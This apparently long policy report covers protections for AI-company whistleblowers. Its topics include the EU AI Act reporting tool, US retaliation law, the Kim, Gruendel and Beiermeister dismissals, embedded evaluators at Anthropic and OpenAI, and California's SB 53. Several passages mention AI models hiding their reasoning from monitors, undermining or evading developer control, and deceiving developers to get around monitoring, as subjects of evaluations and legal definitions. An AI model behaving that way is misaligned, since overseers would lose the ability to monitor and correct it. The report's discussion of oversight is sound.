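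An employer that punishes someone who has reported has to prove that it acted for another reason. A confidentiality agreement cannot remove these rights. The directive also protects some people who go to the press, for example when the authorities have failed to act in time or when the public is in imminent danger. No general US rule does the same for AI company staff.

Article 87 of the AI Act extended the directive to breaches of the Act from 2 August 2026. Creatives Unite's *Commission launches Whistleblower Tool for AI Act* (2025), published when the tool opened, gave the same date. The directive therefore did not yet fully protect people who used the tool in its first eight months. The Commission acknowledged the gap and pointed to the tool's encryption, according to Digital Watch's *EU unveils AI whistleblower tool*. BABL AI's *EU Launches Secure Whistleblower Tool to Report Suspected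 AI Act Violations* noted that the directive already covered product safety, data privacy and consumer protection, so some early users may have had protection anyway.

Most frontier developers are American, and many of the people who know their models best work in California. The Commission describes who can use the tool by their connection to a provider and does not mention where they live, so an Anthropic engineer in San Francisco could apparently use it.

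The protection is much less certain for staff outside the EU. The directive works through the laws and courts of the member states, which probably could not stop a Californian company from dismissing a Californian employee. That employee would have to rely on US law, which may not treat a foreign regulator as an approved recipient. Google DeepMind's staff in London are also outside the EU. Staff in these places can use the tool to reach an expert regulator with real powers, but anonymity may be their only protection.

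### The choice of agencies in the United States

The United States has no federal counterpart to the AI Office. In July 2026, Ganz and Koch compared how well insiders and regulators can detect risks, and referred to "hypothetical regulators". An employee therefore has to work out which existing agency has the power to address the concern.

The SEC and the Federal Trade Commission have experienced investigators who specialize in finance and consumer protection. If a company publicly misrepresented a safety test, either agency might have grounds to investigate whether the statement misled investors or consumers, but neither is responsible for deciding whether the model was safe to release.

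Shane Jones took his complaint about Microsoft's image generator to the Federal Trade Commission and the Senate. Microsoft changed the product but never took it off the market, according to AIWI. Anyone could reproduce the images by typing the same requests, so officials needed no special expertise to see the problem. They would find it harder to assess a report that a model hides its reasoning from the people monitoring it.

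A specialised regulator can do more with a report. Lukasz Krupski, who worked for Tesla, made reports to US safety regulators, and AIWI credits them with contributing to the recall of two million vehicles. The regulators had been investigating Tesla's driver-assistance system since 2021, so the recall might have happened without his reports. But they had the power to require a recall and engineers who could examine the system. No US agency has an equivalent permanent power over a general-purpose model that fails a safety test.

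The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department, has some technical expertise and tests frontier models, but the government set it up to work with companies voluntarily, not to investigate complaints against them. Congressional committees can demand documents and question executives in public, as the Meta hearings showed, but they cannot fine a company and have few staff who could interpret a test log.

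California comes closest to being an exception, because its attorney general can receive reports under SB 53. Soon after the EU tool opened, Ganz and Koch wrote in an opinion article, *SB 53 protects whistleblowers in AI — but asks a lot in return*, that the office had announced it was hiring an AI expert. If someone reported that a model had evaded its developer's control, they wrote, the expert would have to understand the claim, test it and work out what to do about it. One person could understand the claim, but testing it would also require access to the model.

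Ganz and Koch cite an AIWI survey of frontier developers' employees in which every respondent was "not very confident" or "not confident at all" that government would understand their concerns and act on them. They do not give the number of respondents, which makes the result hard to interpret, since unanimity would be far more remarkable among 500 people than among ten. People who answer a whistleblowing charity's questions may also be more worried than their colleagues, or more disappointed with the authorities.

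The question also combined understanding a concern with acting on it, so someone who thought officials would understand but lack the power to respond would have given the same answer as someone who thought they would not understand. Hiring experts would solve only the lack of understanding.

AIWI has since prepared a new survey with Coventry University, open to staff of Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic and Meta. Respondents do not have to name their employer. To try to screen out impostors, AIWI included questions that only someone from the industry could answer. If enough people from several companies take part, the results should show more clearly how common the distrust is. They could also help show whether the EU tool has changed anyone's mind.

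### Getting advice without giving away secrets

Before choosing an agency, an employee may want to know whether a worrying result is as bad as it looks. AIWI's Third Opinion service lets the employee ask a question anonymously through a secure platform and work with AIWI to choose independent experts to answer it. The employee is not supposed to reveal confidential information.

Staff can ask outside experts about a type of problem instead of the incident itself. In Bullock and Arnold's imaginary cyberattack case, an evaluator could ask which tests would show that safeguards against such attacks were adequate, without naming the model, the company or the results. If the experts described tests that the company had not run, the evaluator would have a better reason to pursue the concern. If they described exactly what the company had done, the evaluator might decide to drop it.

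The experts' answers can only be as specific as the question. The experts may not be able to judge a result without knowing how the company ran the test, which is often confidential. An unusual question can also identify the company, or even the team, to someone who knows the field.

Staff can usually tell a lawyer more. The Defend Trade Secrets Act, a federal law from 2016, gives immunity to people who disclose a trade secret in confidence to a lawyer or a government official solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. That immunity is much less useful to someone who has seen a danger that no law forbids. AIWI's Contact Hub lists lawyers who take AI whistleblowing cases for free. AIWI advises insiders to get legal advice before they raise a concern anywhere, even internally, because an early mistake can cause them to lose protection later.

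The Signals Network, a nonprofit that supports whistleblowers, is one of the Contact Hub's partners. It advises people to seek a lawyer and other help as early as possible, even if they plan to disclose anonymously, which "still can come with risks". Psst.org, another nonprofit, lets insiders deposit what they know in an encrypted "digital safe". Its team looks for deposits that fit together, so that several people can come forward at once. This makes it harder for the company to single one of them out, but a lone witness may wait a long time for someone else to deposit related information.

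Most of these organisations take security seriously. People can contact AIWI through the encrypted services Signal and Proton Mail, or through a form on Tor, a network that hides where a message comes from. AIWI tells people taking its survey to use a personal device and a private network. This also makes sense for anyone asking for advice, since an employer may be able to see what staff do on a work laptop.

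AIWI also offers whistleblowers defence grants, which can help with legal bills but are unlikely to replace what an employee stands to lose. Ganz and Koch cite self-reported median pay of about $557,000 a year for Anthropic engineers, roughly half of it in equity. They also point out that many AI workers in the United States are not citizens and could lose the right to stay if their employer dismissed them. Krupski won both of his court cases against Tesla and received about £10,000, but was still unemployed when AIWI described his situation.

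These organisations can help someone write a clear report and choose where to send it. They can't order a company to hand over records or delay a release, so an authority still has to act on the report.

### Evaluators inside the companies

Outsiders can also learn about a company's safety problems without an employee blowing the whistle. In October 2026, six people from METR started work inside Anthropic, as Amodei had promised the month before. Anthropic explained in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it wanted to be publicly accountable for its decisions but could not publish everything relevant to them, because some of the information is commercially sensitive or could help malicious actors.

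Anthropic gives METR's evaluators generous access by the industry's standards. They have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to Сизов (2026), in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*. Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with them as they would with colleagues, so an engineer worried about a test can tell these outside evaluators without leaking anything.

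On 5 November METR published two reports that relied on extensive non-public data. One concerned a claim in Anthropic's public risk report from August that AI was making the company's research significantly faster "but not yet by a factor of 2". Anthropic was less certain in the private version. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the company's central estimate was just below two, and that the company added that the true figure might plausibly be higher. METR calculated from numbers in the private version that one of the main indicators implied a factor of 1.97.

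The difference mattered because Anthropic has an early-warning threshold for this kind of acceleration. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with the company that the risk of catastrophe from its July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold. An employee who leaked the private report to a newspaper might have lost their job. METR could tell the public about the disagreement because it had Anthropic's permission.

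METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that the evaluators freely shared their main conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they found most informative from the public version. Anthropic said the redactions were meant to remove information that could speed up other developers. METR listed the important evidence that it could and could not discuss, so readers know roughly what is missing.

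This limitation matters because METR also wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so another expert might have read it differently. The AI researcher Ajeya Cotra had warned about relying on private judgement in this way. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) argued that there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to escape human control, so it is too early to talk of "auditing" companies' claims about it. METR has to develop many of its own rules, whereas an accountant checks a company's books against established ones.

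### OpenAI's narrower pilots

Altman had promised that evaluators at OpenAI would have "employee-like access" too. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors. METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest training run of its kind. Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, will mainly advise OpenAI's own researchers but will also publish some findings.

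Apollo and Transluce have described their terms in detail. The table compares them with METR's terms at Anthropic.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | Ongoing | Four months | Six weeks |
| Subject | Risks, incidents and safety practices | Whether models try to undermine control over them | The quality of OpenAI's alignment tests |
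| Contact with staff | Staff may share information as with colleagues | Pre-approved staff; OpenAI must be told before substantive talks with others | Not described in its announcement |
| What the company can redact | Narrow categories fixed in advance, such as customer data and model designs | Confidential information, but not findings merely because they are unfavourable | Intellectual property and other non-public information |
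| What the evaluator can say about redactions | Whether it thinks they are justified | How they affect its conclusions | Whether they meaningfully affected its conclusions |

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. OpenAI approves the staff Transluce sends and decides on any request for more access. Transluce takes no payment and will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. It can take disputes to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will also receive its complete findings.

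Of the restrictions on assessors, those on talking to staff matter most for whistleblowing. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, as saying that only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees. None can read the company's internal Slack messages. Von Arx thought interviews were important because employees can point out what assessors have missed.

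An OpenAI employee who has not been approved cannot raise a concern with Apollo in confidence, because Apollo has to involve the company before the conversation goes far. Even with approved staff, Apollo can't publish what it learns in a discussion unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, according to terms quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026). If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions. The confirmation rule keeps rumours out of the reports but gives OpenAI some control over what the public hears from its staff.

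OpenAI said in response that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. It also told NPR that assessors can ask to talk to more employees. Mowshowitz welcomed the pilots because nobody had forced OpenAI to start them, but he thought they fell short of what Altman had promised. Tomek Korbak, one of the three safety researchers OpenAI dismissed in October, accused the company of quietly walking back an "awkward overpromise".

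Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them. This is sensible when a finding would help attackers, and security researchers commonly give software companies time for the same reason. A delay is harder to justify when the finding is about how the company makes decisions, because attackers couldn't use it.

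### How far evaluators can replace whistleblowers

Anthropic compares its arrangement with banking, where examiners work inside the largest banks. But bank examiners work for a government regulator, and a bank cannot send them away. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) objected in September that Anthropic could revoke any authority METR had over it. Gyges also doubted METR's independence. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that hosts some of those employees.

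METR's November reports partly answer the second complaint, because METR publicly disagreed with Anthropic about an important threshold within weeks of starting work there. They do not answer the first complaint. Anthropic gave up the right to veto METR's publications, but it can presumably still end the arrangement, and that may affect how hard METR presses.

The evaluators understand reports well, probably better than any government office except the AI Office, but they do less well on the other requirements. Anthropic may be able to see a message that an employee sends to METR on company equipment. METR can publish its conclusions but cannot order the company to stop a training run. An employee who talks to an evaluator may also have no legal protection, since most US laws cover reports to the employer or to public authorities.

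Outside evaluators also have little protection. According to Ganz and Koch, legislators removed protections for them from SB 53 at the last minute, so a non-disclosure agreement could forbid an evaluator from taking an ignored concern to a regulator. METR and the others have negotiated rights to publish, which reduce this problem but depend on contracts with the companies. Ganz and Koch's guide recommends giving evaluators the same legal protection as employees.

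The evaluators also have the most trouble informing the public about models that companies use only internally, which outsiders know least about. OpenAI will let Transluce examine at least one such model, but the agreement forbids Transluce to publish results about it. If Transluce finds that this model hides its reasoning, it can tell OpenAI and the board's safety committee. The public would find out only if OpenAI or a whistleblower disclosed it.

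## Dismissal after raising concerns, and what existing US law covers

Whistleblower laws limit at-will employment by forbidding dismissal for particular reasons, and a dismissed employee's case has to fall under one of them. Between September 2025 and January 2026, three people who had raised safety concerns lost their jobs: Devin Kim at xAI, Robert Gruendel at the robotics company Figure AI and Ryan Beiermeister at OpenAI. Kim and Gruendel sued, but both had lost their jobs before SB 53 took effect, so they have to rely on older law.

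### The steps of a retaliation claim

For staff at frontier developers, the most important of the older laws is section 1102.5 of the California Labor Code, according to LawAI's *How to design AI whistleblower legislation*, a guide from the legal think tank that also published Bullock and Arnold's work. A claim under that section has five parts:

1. **Protected disclosure.** The employee proves that they reported something they had reasonable cause to believe broke a law or regulation. They can report to a government agency, a manager with authority over them, or a colleague with the power to investigate or correct the problem.
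2. **Knowledge.** The employee proves that the employer knew of the report, or believed that they had made one or might make one.
3. **Punishment.** The employee proves that the employer dismissed them, demoted them or harmed their job in some other significant way.
4. **Causal link.** The employee proves that the report contributed to the decision. It need not have been the only reason or even the main one.
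5. **The employer's other reason.** The employer can still win by proving that it would have done the same thing, for legitimate and independent reasons, if the employee had said nothing.

The employee must show that each of the first four points is more likely true than not. The employer must prove the fifth by "clear and convincing" evidence, a considerably higher standard. The California Supreme Court confirmed this division in *Lawson v. PPG Architectural Finishes* (2022). Wallen Lawson, who worked for a paint manufacturer, had reported that his supervisor was telling staff to mix slow-selling paint to the wrong colour so the company would not have to buy it back. A federal trial court rejected his claim using a test from discrimination law, under which the employer offers a legitimate reason and the employee must then prove that it is a pretext. The state Supreme Court held that this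 was the wrong test for section 1102.5.

Since 2024, California law has also presumed retaliation when an employer punishes someone within 90 days of a protected disclosure. The employer can rebut the presumption with evidence, and the presumption does not apply to reports the law does not protect.

### A patchwork of laws

No single federal statute protects all private-sector whistleblowers. LawAI describes the existing protections as a mix of federal laws for particular industries and subjects, state laws, and rules that judges have developed. The table shows how the main statutes applied to AI staff in 2025.

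| Law | Reports it protects | Does it cover dangers that break no law? | Main limit for AI staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal railroad and food safety laws | Safety reports by workers in those industries | Some do | None covers AI development |
| Occupational Safety and Health Act | Complaints about workplace safety | Only dangers to workers | The employee has 30 days to complain and cannot sue |
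| Sarbanes-Oxley Act | Reports of fraud on shareholders or breaches of SEC rules | No | Mainly covers listed companies |
| Dodd-Frank Act | Reports of securities violations to the SEC | No | The employee must go to the SEC before the punishment |
| California Labor Code, section 1102.5 | Reports of a breach of any law or regulation | No | The employee needs a law to point to |
| New York Labor Law, section 740 | Reports of lawbreaking or of danger to the public | Yes | The danger must be "substantial and specific" |
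| Illinois Whistleblower Act | Reports of lawbreaking or of danger to the public | Yes | Most frontier AI staff work in other states |

Securities laws can protect employees who raise safety concerns if the company has misled investors about the problem. Attaullah Baig could use Sarbanes-Oxley against Meta because it is a listed company. His case began at the Labor Department, where that law requires employees to complain before suing. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were all privately owned in 2025, but their staff could still have relied on Dodd-Frank if they had first reported to the SEC, a condition the US Supreme Court confirmed in *Digital Realty v. Somers* (2018). Most engineers would tell a manager first, and one who was fired before reporting to the SEC would have no claim under that act.

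Section 1102.5 protects employees who report internally and forbids company policies that stop staff from whistleblowing. But it only covers reports of suspected violations of law, so the evaluator in Bullock and Arnold's hypothetical cyberattack case might have no claim. SB 53 has since filled part of this gap.

Employees often cannot know whether a new practice is legal. Bullock and Arnold cited Napster, the music-sharing service founded in 1999, whose legality was unclear until the courts ruled on it. Lower courts then found some of its successors lawful, but the Supreme Court disagreed in 2005. Section 1102.5 helps by requiring only a reasonable belief that a law was broken, even if that belief is wrong. Still, someone who reported Napster in its first year would have had trouble explaining which law it was breaking.

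New York comes closer to what AI staff have asked for. Under section 740, an employee need only reasonably believe that the employer's activity poses a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. The section protects reports to a supervisor, and also reports to a public body if the employee first made a good-faith effort to warn the employer. That warning is not required in some cases, such as when the danger is imminent and serious. The evaluator in the cyberattack case would have a good chance of protection in New York, though a court would have to decide whether the danger is specific enough when nobody has yet tried to misuse the model.

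Judges in many states also let employees sue for wrongful discharge if their employer dismissed them for a reason that violates clearly established public policy. LawAI warns that even a lawyer often can't predict whether a court will accept such a claim. In California the policy has to come from a constitution, statute or regulation, so the claim is little help to someone who reports a danger that no law covers. The employee must also meet a stricter causation standard, by showing that the protected act was a substantial motivating reason for the dismissal.

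### Arbitration clauses

Many employers make new staff agree to take disputes to arbitration. These employees can still report to an agency, but they have to contest a dismissal in a hearing that is usually closed to the public and the press. If they lose, or win and accept a confidential settlement, outsiders may never hear of the safety concern.

These arbitration clauses are hard to escape. California passed a law to stop employers from requiring them, but in 2023 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers the state, ruled that federal arbitration law overrides it. In April 2026, according to HRD's *Ninth Circuit shields employer arbitration agreements from mass invalidation tactic*, the same court rejected a tactic that could have struck down hundreds of a travel-nursing agency's arbitration agreements at once. Under those agreements, an arbitrator decides both employment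 disputes and whether the agreement itself is valid.

Congress has barred employers from forcing Sarbanes-Oxley claims into arbitration, and a 2021 act also exempts disputes about sexual harassment and assault. On 10 November 2026 the Ninth Circuit applied the 2021 act to eight people who say SpaceX fired them for complaining about Elon Musk's sexually charged social media posts. Law360's *9th Circ. Says SpaceX Firing Fight Can Stay Out Of Arbitration* reports that they may sue in court and did not have to "adequately allege" harassment first. The judges split two to one, according to *Sexual harassment claims can trump SpaceX’s arbitration clauses* (Holland, 2026). A brief listed in the American Association for Justice's *Holland-Thielen v. SpaceX* (2026) shows that the parties also disputed whether the exemption covers all of the plaintiffs' claims or only those about harassment.

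The ruling helps those eight people, but not an engineer whose only complaint is that a chatbot can help someone build a weapon. Such an engineer has no exemption under section 1102.5. It is not publicly known whether Kim signed an arbitration clause at xAI, now part of SpaceX. If he did, the company could ask the court to send his case to an arbitrator.

### Devin Kim and xAI

Kim was an early employee of xAI. According to the Center for AI Safety's *CAIS Names Former xAI Leader Devin Kim President* (2026), he led work on the tools and infrastructure for post-training, the stage at which developers shape how a finished model behaves. He says he repeatedly told his superiors that xAI was neglecting safety in developing its Grok chatbot. Daily Journal's *Former xAI engineer alleges retaliation over AI safety warnings* (2026) lists discrimination, misinformation and help with dangerous weapons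 among the risks he raised.

Claims Journal's *xAI Accused of Illegally Firing Engineer Who Raised Safety Concerns* (2026), which carries a Reuters report, gives the fullest account of the lawsuit. Kim says that Musk expected the company to test its models properly, but that Jimmy Ba, an xAI co-founder and Kim's supervisor, ignored those instructions and rejected the safeguards Kim wanted. Ba abruptly dismissed Kim in September 2025, just before Kim was due to present on AI safety to the company's leadership. Kim sued xAI and SpaceX in Santa Clara County on 9 June 2026 for retaliation and wrongful discharge, seeking unspecified damages.

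The public therefore learned of a 2025 dismissal nine months after it happened. AIWI's list of anonymous disclosures ended in February 2026, too early to include it. Grok's flood of sexualised images also began and ended in those months, while regulators had no public sign that a senior engineer said he had lost his job over the chatbot's safety. California allows three years for a claim under section 1102.5, so Kim did not have to file sooner. He sued a week after the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit focused on large-scale AI risks, named him its president, and three days before SpaceX's planned initial public offering. He may have timed the lawsuit to put pressure on SpaceX, but the timing has no bearing on why Ba dismissed him.

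The first part of the claim is the hardest for Kim to establish because in 2025 no US law set a safety standard for chatbots. His lawyers argue that xAI's neglect of safety "virtually guaranteed that the Company would commit unlawful acts", ranging from encouraging discrimination to spreading weapons of mass destruction. They are presenting his warning about danger as a report of lawbreaking, which section 1102.5 protects.

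A court could reject the argument, because the section covers information that discloses a violation, and Kim was largely predicting one. A California appeals court also held in *Mize-Kurzman v. Marin Community College District* (2012) that debatable disagreements about policy are not protected. xAI could argue that Kim wanted more money and staff for safety, Ba did not, and the decision was Ba's to make. The weapons example has the further weakness that the federal ban on helping people obtain biological weapons applies to those who do so knowingly, and a company that carelessly releases a product may not have that knowledge.

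Kim has some replies. Section 1102.5 also protects employees who refuse to take part in something that would break the law, and Kim says xAI pressed him to bypass safety features (Kang, *xAI Safety*, 2026). If he refused and can name the law that bypassing them would have broken, he doesn't need to show that a violation had already occurred. The section also bars employers from retaliating because they believe an employee may disclose a violation, which fits a dismissal on the eve of a presentation. Discrimination is probably the best subject for his claim because the laws against it are old and broad, though a chatbot's bigoted remark isn't automatically illegal discrimination by the company that made it.

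Neither xAI nor SpaceX immediately responded when Reuters asked about the lawsuit. The press does not appear to have reported a formal answer in court or any ruling, so Kim's allegations remain untested. On 16 October 2026, New York City Council held a hearing on the company's AI safety. Kim testified that only three of its 200 technical employees had worked on AI safety training in his time there, according to BKReader's *NYC Council Holds Follow-Up AI Safety Hearing on SpaceXAI*. He also said that his boss had called AI safety useless because AI would kill everyone anyway.

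Gabriela Castillo Madrid, a government affairs manager who appeared for the company under subpoena, said under oath that she was unaware of Kim's dismissal and his allegations. Julie Menin, the council's speaker, told reporters she believed Castillo Madrid was lying, Kang reported. Her answer is surprising for someone in that job, because national news outlets had covered the lawsuit four months earlier. But it matters little to Kim's claim, which depends on what Ba knew in September 2025. Menin has introduced a city bill that would give whistleblowers a share of the fines recovered from AI companies that break the law.

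### Robert Gruendel and Figure AI

Gruendel, who was head of product safety at the humanoid robot maker Figure AI, sued the company in federal court in California in November 2025. According to his complaint, which CNBC reported, he had warned the chief executive, Brett Adcock, and the chief engineer that the robots were strong enough to fracture a human skull. He said one had malfunctioned and cut a quarter-inch-deep gash in a steel refrigerator door. He also said that Figure had shown a safety plan to two prospective investors, then gutted it the same month their funding round closed.

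Figure dismissed him in September 2025, days after what he called his most direct and best documented complaints. He had received a raise less than a year before. He says the company gave a change in business direction as the reason. After he sued, a spokesperson said Figure had dismissed him for poor performance and would discredit his "falsehoods" in court.

His position is stronger than Kim's in two ways. First, he can more easily name a law that Figure might have broken. A robot that could injure the people working beside it is a familiar kind of hazard, California has detailed workplace safety rules, and misleading investors is illegal even for a private company. Second, he can point to two different explanations for his dismissal, and juries tend to distrust an employer that changes its story. Figure could answer that the reasons are compatible, since a company that changes direction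 may decide that someone is no longer doing the job it needs.

### Ryan Beiermeister and OpenAI

Beiermeister led OpenAI's product policy team, which writes the rules on how people may use the company's products. The Wall Street Journal reported in February 2026 that OpenAI had dismissed her in early January, after a leave of absence. The company told her it was dismissing her for sex discrimination against a male colleague. She called the allegation "absolutely false".

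Before her dismissal, she told colleagues that she opposed letting ChatGPT produce erotica for adults. She thought OpenAI's measures against child exploitation material weren't good enough, and that the company could not reliably keep adult content away from teenagers. OpenAI said she had made valuable contributions and that her departure had nothing to do with any issue she had raised.

Beiermeister has not publicly accused OpenAI of firing her for those objections, so outsiders can say only that her dismissal followed them. OpenAI had already postponed the feature over a concern close to one of hers before it dismissed her. That makes retaliation a little less likely, though a manager can resent an objection that turned out to be correct. OpenAI's stated reason is also more specific than Figure's. An employer must investigate a discrimination complaint and can dismiss the person accused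 if it finds the complaint justified.

If she sued under section 1102.5, she would first have to show that she had reported a likely breach of the law. Erotica for adults is generally legal, but child exploitation material is not, so the law would protect her warnings about the safeguards better than her opposition to the feature as a whole. The court would then consider facts that are not public: who made the discrimination complaint and when, whether the investigator knew about her objections, and how OpenAI had treated other executives accused of something similar.

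### Why causation is hard to prove

An employer that wants to dismiss a critic rarely writes down the reason, and under at-will employment it doesn't have to give one. The evidence of its motives is in messages between managers. The employee usually can't read these, and loses any access to them on the day of dismissal. Copying files beforehand may breach a confidentiality agreement and give the company a legitimate reason for the dismissal. An employee who sues can demand the messages, but only after months of expense, and arbitrators often allow fewer such demands than courts do.

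The timing of a dismissal is the evidence of retaliation that employees most often have, but it is weaker evidence for safety staff. If a salesman reports fraud once and is fired a week later, the timing strongly suggests retaliation to a jury. Gruendel's job at Figure was to find hazards and complain about them, so a recent complaint would have preceded his dismissal whenever it happened. California protects reports that are part of someone's job, but a company can still argue that it heard such reports constantly and punished nobody for them.

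Kim faces a version of this argument, because by his own account he complained repeatedly and kept his job for some time. His best answer is that the planned presentation was different because it would have taken his complaints past Ba to the company's leaders, who may not have known that Ba was ignoring Musk's instructions. Kim's account becomes much more convincing if messages show that Ba knew what the presentation would cover, and much weaker if they show that Ba had decided to replace him weeks before anyone scheduled it.

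A safety lead who keeps objecting to a launch may see this as whistleblowing, while their manager sees it as poor performance. The manager may find them slow, negative or hard to work with, and sometimes that is a fair description. California's rule that the employer must prove its alternative reason by clear and convincing evidence helps employees most in these cases, since a vague complaint about attitude is unlikely to be enough. Performance reviews from before the first safety complaint carry more weight than later ones, because the manager had no complaint to punish when writing them.

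An employee can strengthen a retaliation claim by putting the concern in writing, dating it, and naming the law the company may be breaking. This creates evidence that the employee raised the concern and that the employer knew about it.

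## California's protections under SB 53

Since 1 January 2026, SB 53, the state's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, has let some AI company staff in California report a public danger without naming a law it breaks. The act added sections 1107 to 1107.2 to the Labor Code to create this right. It also imposed new safety duties on the companies, so all their employees can now report more kinds of violations under the older section 1102.5.

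### Who the law covers

SB 53 defines a frontier developer as anyone who has trained, or started training, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. A large frontier developer also had revenue above $500 million in the previous year, including its affiliates' revenue. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* named xAI and OpenAI as the only publicly known frontier developers in late January 2026, and OpenAI as the only large one. Training runs have grown since, so the law probably covers more companies now.

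Only a "covered employee" can use the new right to report danger. This means an employee responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Section 1107, as published by FindLaw, lists four kinds of incident:

1. Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), alters them or steals them, and this causes death, injury or property damage.
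2. A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
3. A loss of control over a model causes death or injury.
4. A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

It is unclear how many people have this responsibility. According to LawAI, a broad reading could include anyone working on information security, because they help prevent the theft of model weights, while a narrow reading would include only the safety team members who deal with catastrophic risks. LawAI thought that most employees whose work relates to AI safety were likely to be covered, but that a court might have to decide. Until then, an engineer whose written duties mention these risks has a stronger case for being covered than one who only notices them.

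### What a covered employee can report

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of three things:

- give expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carry out a cyberattack, or act in a way that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, with no meaningful human oversight
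- evade the control of its developer or user

The definition excludes risks from information already public in similar form, from lawful activity of the federal government, and from other software where the model did not materially contribute to the harm. Section 1107.2 adds that a fall in equity value does not count as property damage, so a model that caused only a stock market crash would not meet the threshold.

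To be protected under section 1107.1, a covered employee must have reasonable cause to believe either that the developer's activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety because of a catastrophic risk, or that the developer has broken SB 53's transparency rules. The employee can still be protected if that belief turns out to be wrong.

The evaluator in Bullock and Arnold's hypothetical cyberattack case would probably fail the danger test. Users of that model direct the attacks themselves, and the expected damage is tens of millions of dollars, not a billion.

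A covered employee can report to the attorney general, including through an existing whistleblower hotline, or to a federal authority. They can also tell a manager with authority over them, or another covered employee who has the power to investigate or correct the problem. The law does not define "federal authority", and LawAI warned that the phrase may not include members of Congress. The law does not protect disclosures to the press or the public, even when the danger is imminent. It also does not list the Office of Emergency Services, the state agency that receives the companies' incident reports, among the permitted recipients.

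A frontier developer may not adopt or enforce a contract that stops covered employees from making these reports. The law doesn't mention threats to vested equity like the one OpenAI once put in its exit papers, but taking someone's equity because they made a protected disclosure would presumably be retaliation.

### The anonymous internal process

Large frontier developers must give covered employees a reasonable way to report anonymously inside the company. Employees can use it if they believe in good faith that their information shows a catastrophic danger or a breach of the transparency rules. The company must update the employee every month on its investigation and its response. At least once a quarter, it must share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors, except any whom the employee has accused.

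The quarterly rule stops a manager from hiding a complaint from the directors, but they may not hear of it for three months, and a company can release a new model in that time.

All frontier developers must also tell covered employees about their rights. They can post a permanent notice in the workplace, give the same information to new staff and periodically remind remote staff. Or they can send all covered employees a written notice each year and have them acknowledge it.

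LawAI pointed out that the two standards of belief can leave an employee unprotected. An employee needs only good faith to use the internal process, but needs reasonable cause to be protected from retaliation. Someone who honestly reports a concern on thin evidence may therefore have no claim under section 1107.1 if the company identifies and fires them, even though they used the process properly. The law does not explicitly forbid a company from trying to identify the person who made a report, and this is easier if only covered employees can use the process, because fewer people could have made it.

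The law also does not define "reasonable". Apparently, a company's own lawyers could run the process, and so could an executive whose decisions are the subject of the complaint.

### What a dismissed employee can win

A covered employee who sues under section 1107.1 benefits from the same split in the burden of proof as under section 1102.5, but section 1107.1 does not include the 90-day presumption of retaliation. If the employee wins, the court can make the company pay their legal fees.

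The employee can also ask for a temporary court order while the case continues. The judge must grant appropriate relief if there is reasonable cause to believe that the company broke the law, and must consider whether refusing would discourage other covered employees from using their rights. An appeal does not suspend the order. A temporary order could matter more than the final judgment, because a case could take three years to win, and by then the model in question may have long been on the market.

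In *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, Luskin (2025), a technology policy researcher at Princeton, considered the rest of the remedies vague. The section does not mention back pay, compensatory damages or punitive damages, and it allows arbitration agreements. Luskin expected employees and companies to spend years litigating what relief is available. However, the section's remedies add to those in other state laws, and LawAI assumed that an employee who won a case could get damages.

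The official penalties for retaliation are small. According to LawAI, the state can fine a company up to $10,000, compared with up to $1 million for other violations of SB 53. The maximum fine for retaliation is 0.002 percent of annual revenue for the smallest company that counts as a large frontier developer.

### Why the transparency duties matter to whistleblowers

Before SB 53, a company that ignored its own safety policy usually broke no law. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis of the nearly final bill, describes duties that changed this. The table gives an example of what an employee could report under each duty.

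| Duty | Who has it | Reportable violation |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and comply with it | Large developers | A team skips a test that the framework requires |
| Publish a report with each new model | All, though only large developers must summarise their risk assessments | A large developer leaves out the results of its assessment |
| Report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, and tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | All | Managers decide to keep an incident quiet |
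| Send the state summaries of the risks from models used internally, normally every three months | Large developers | The company sends no summary |
| Make no materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk | All | An executive misdescribes the results of a weapons test |

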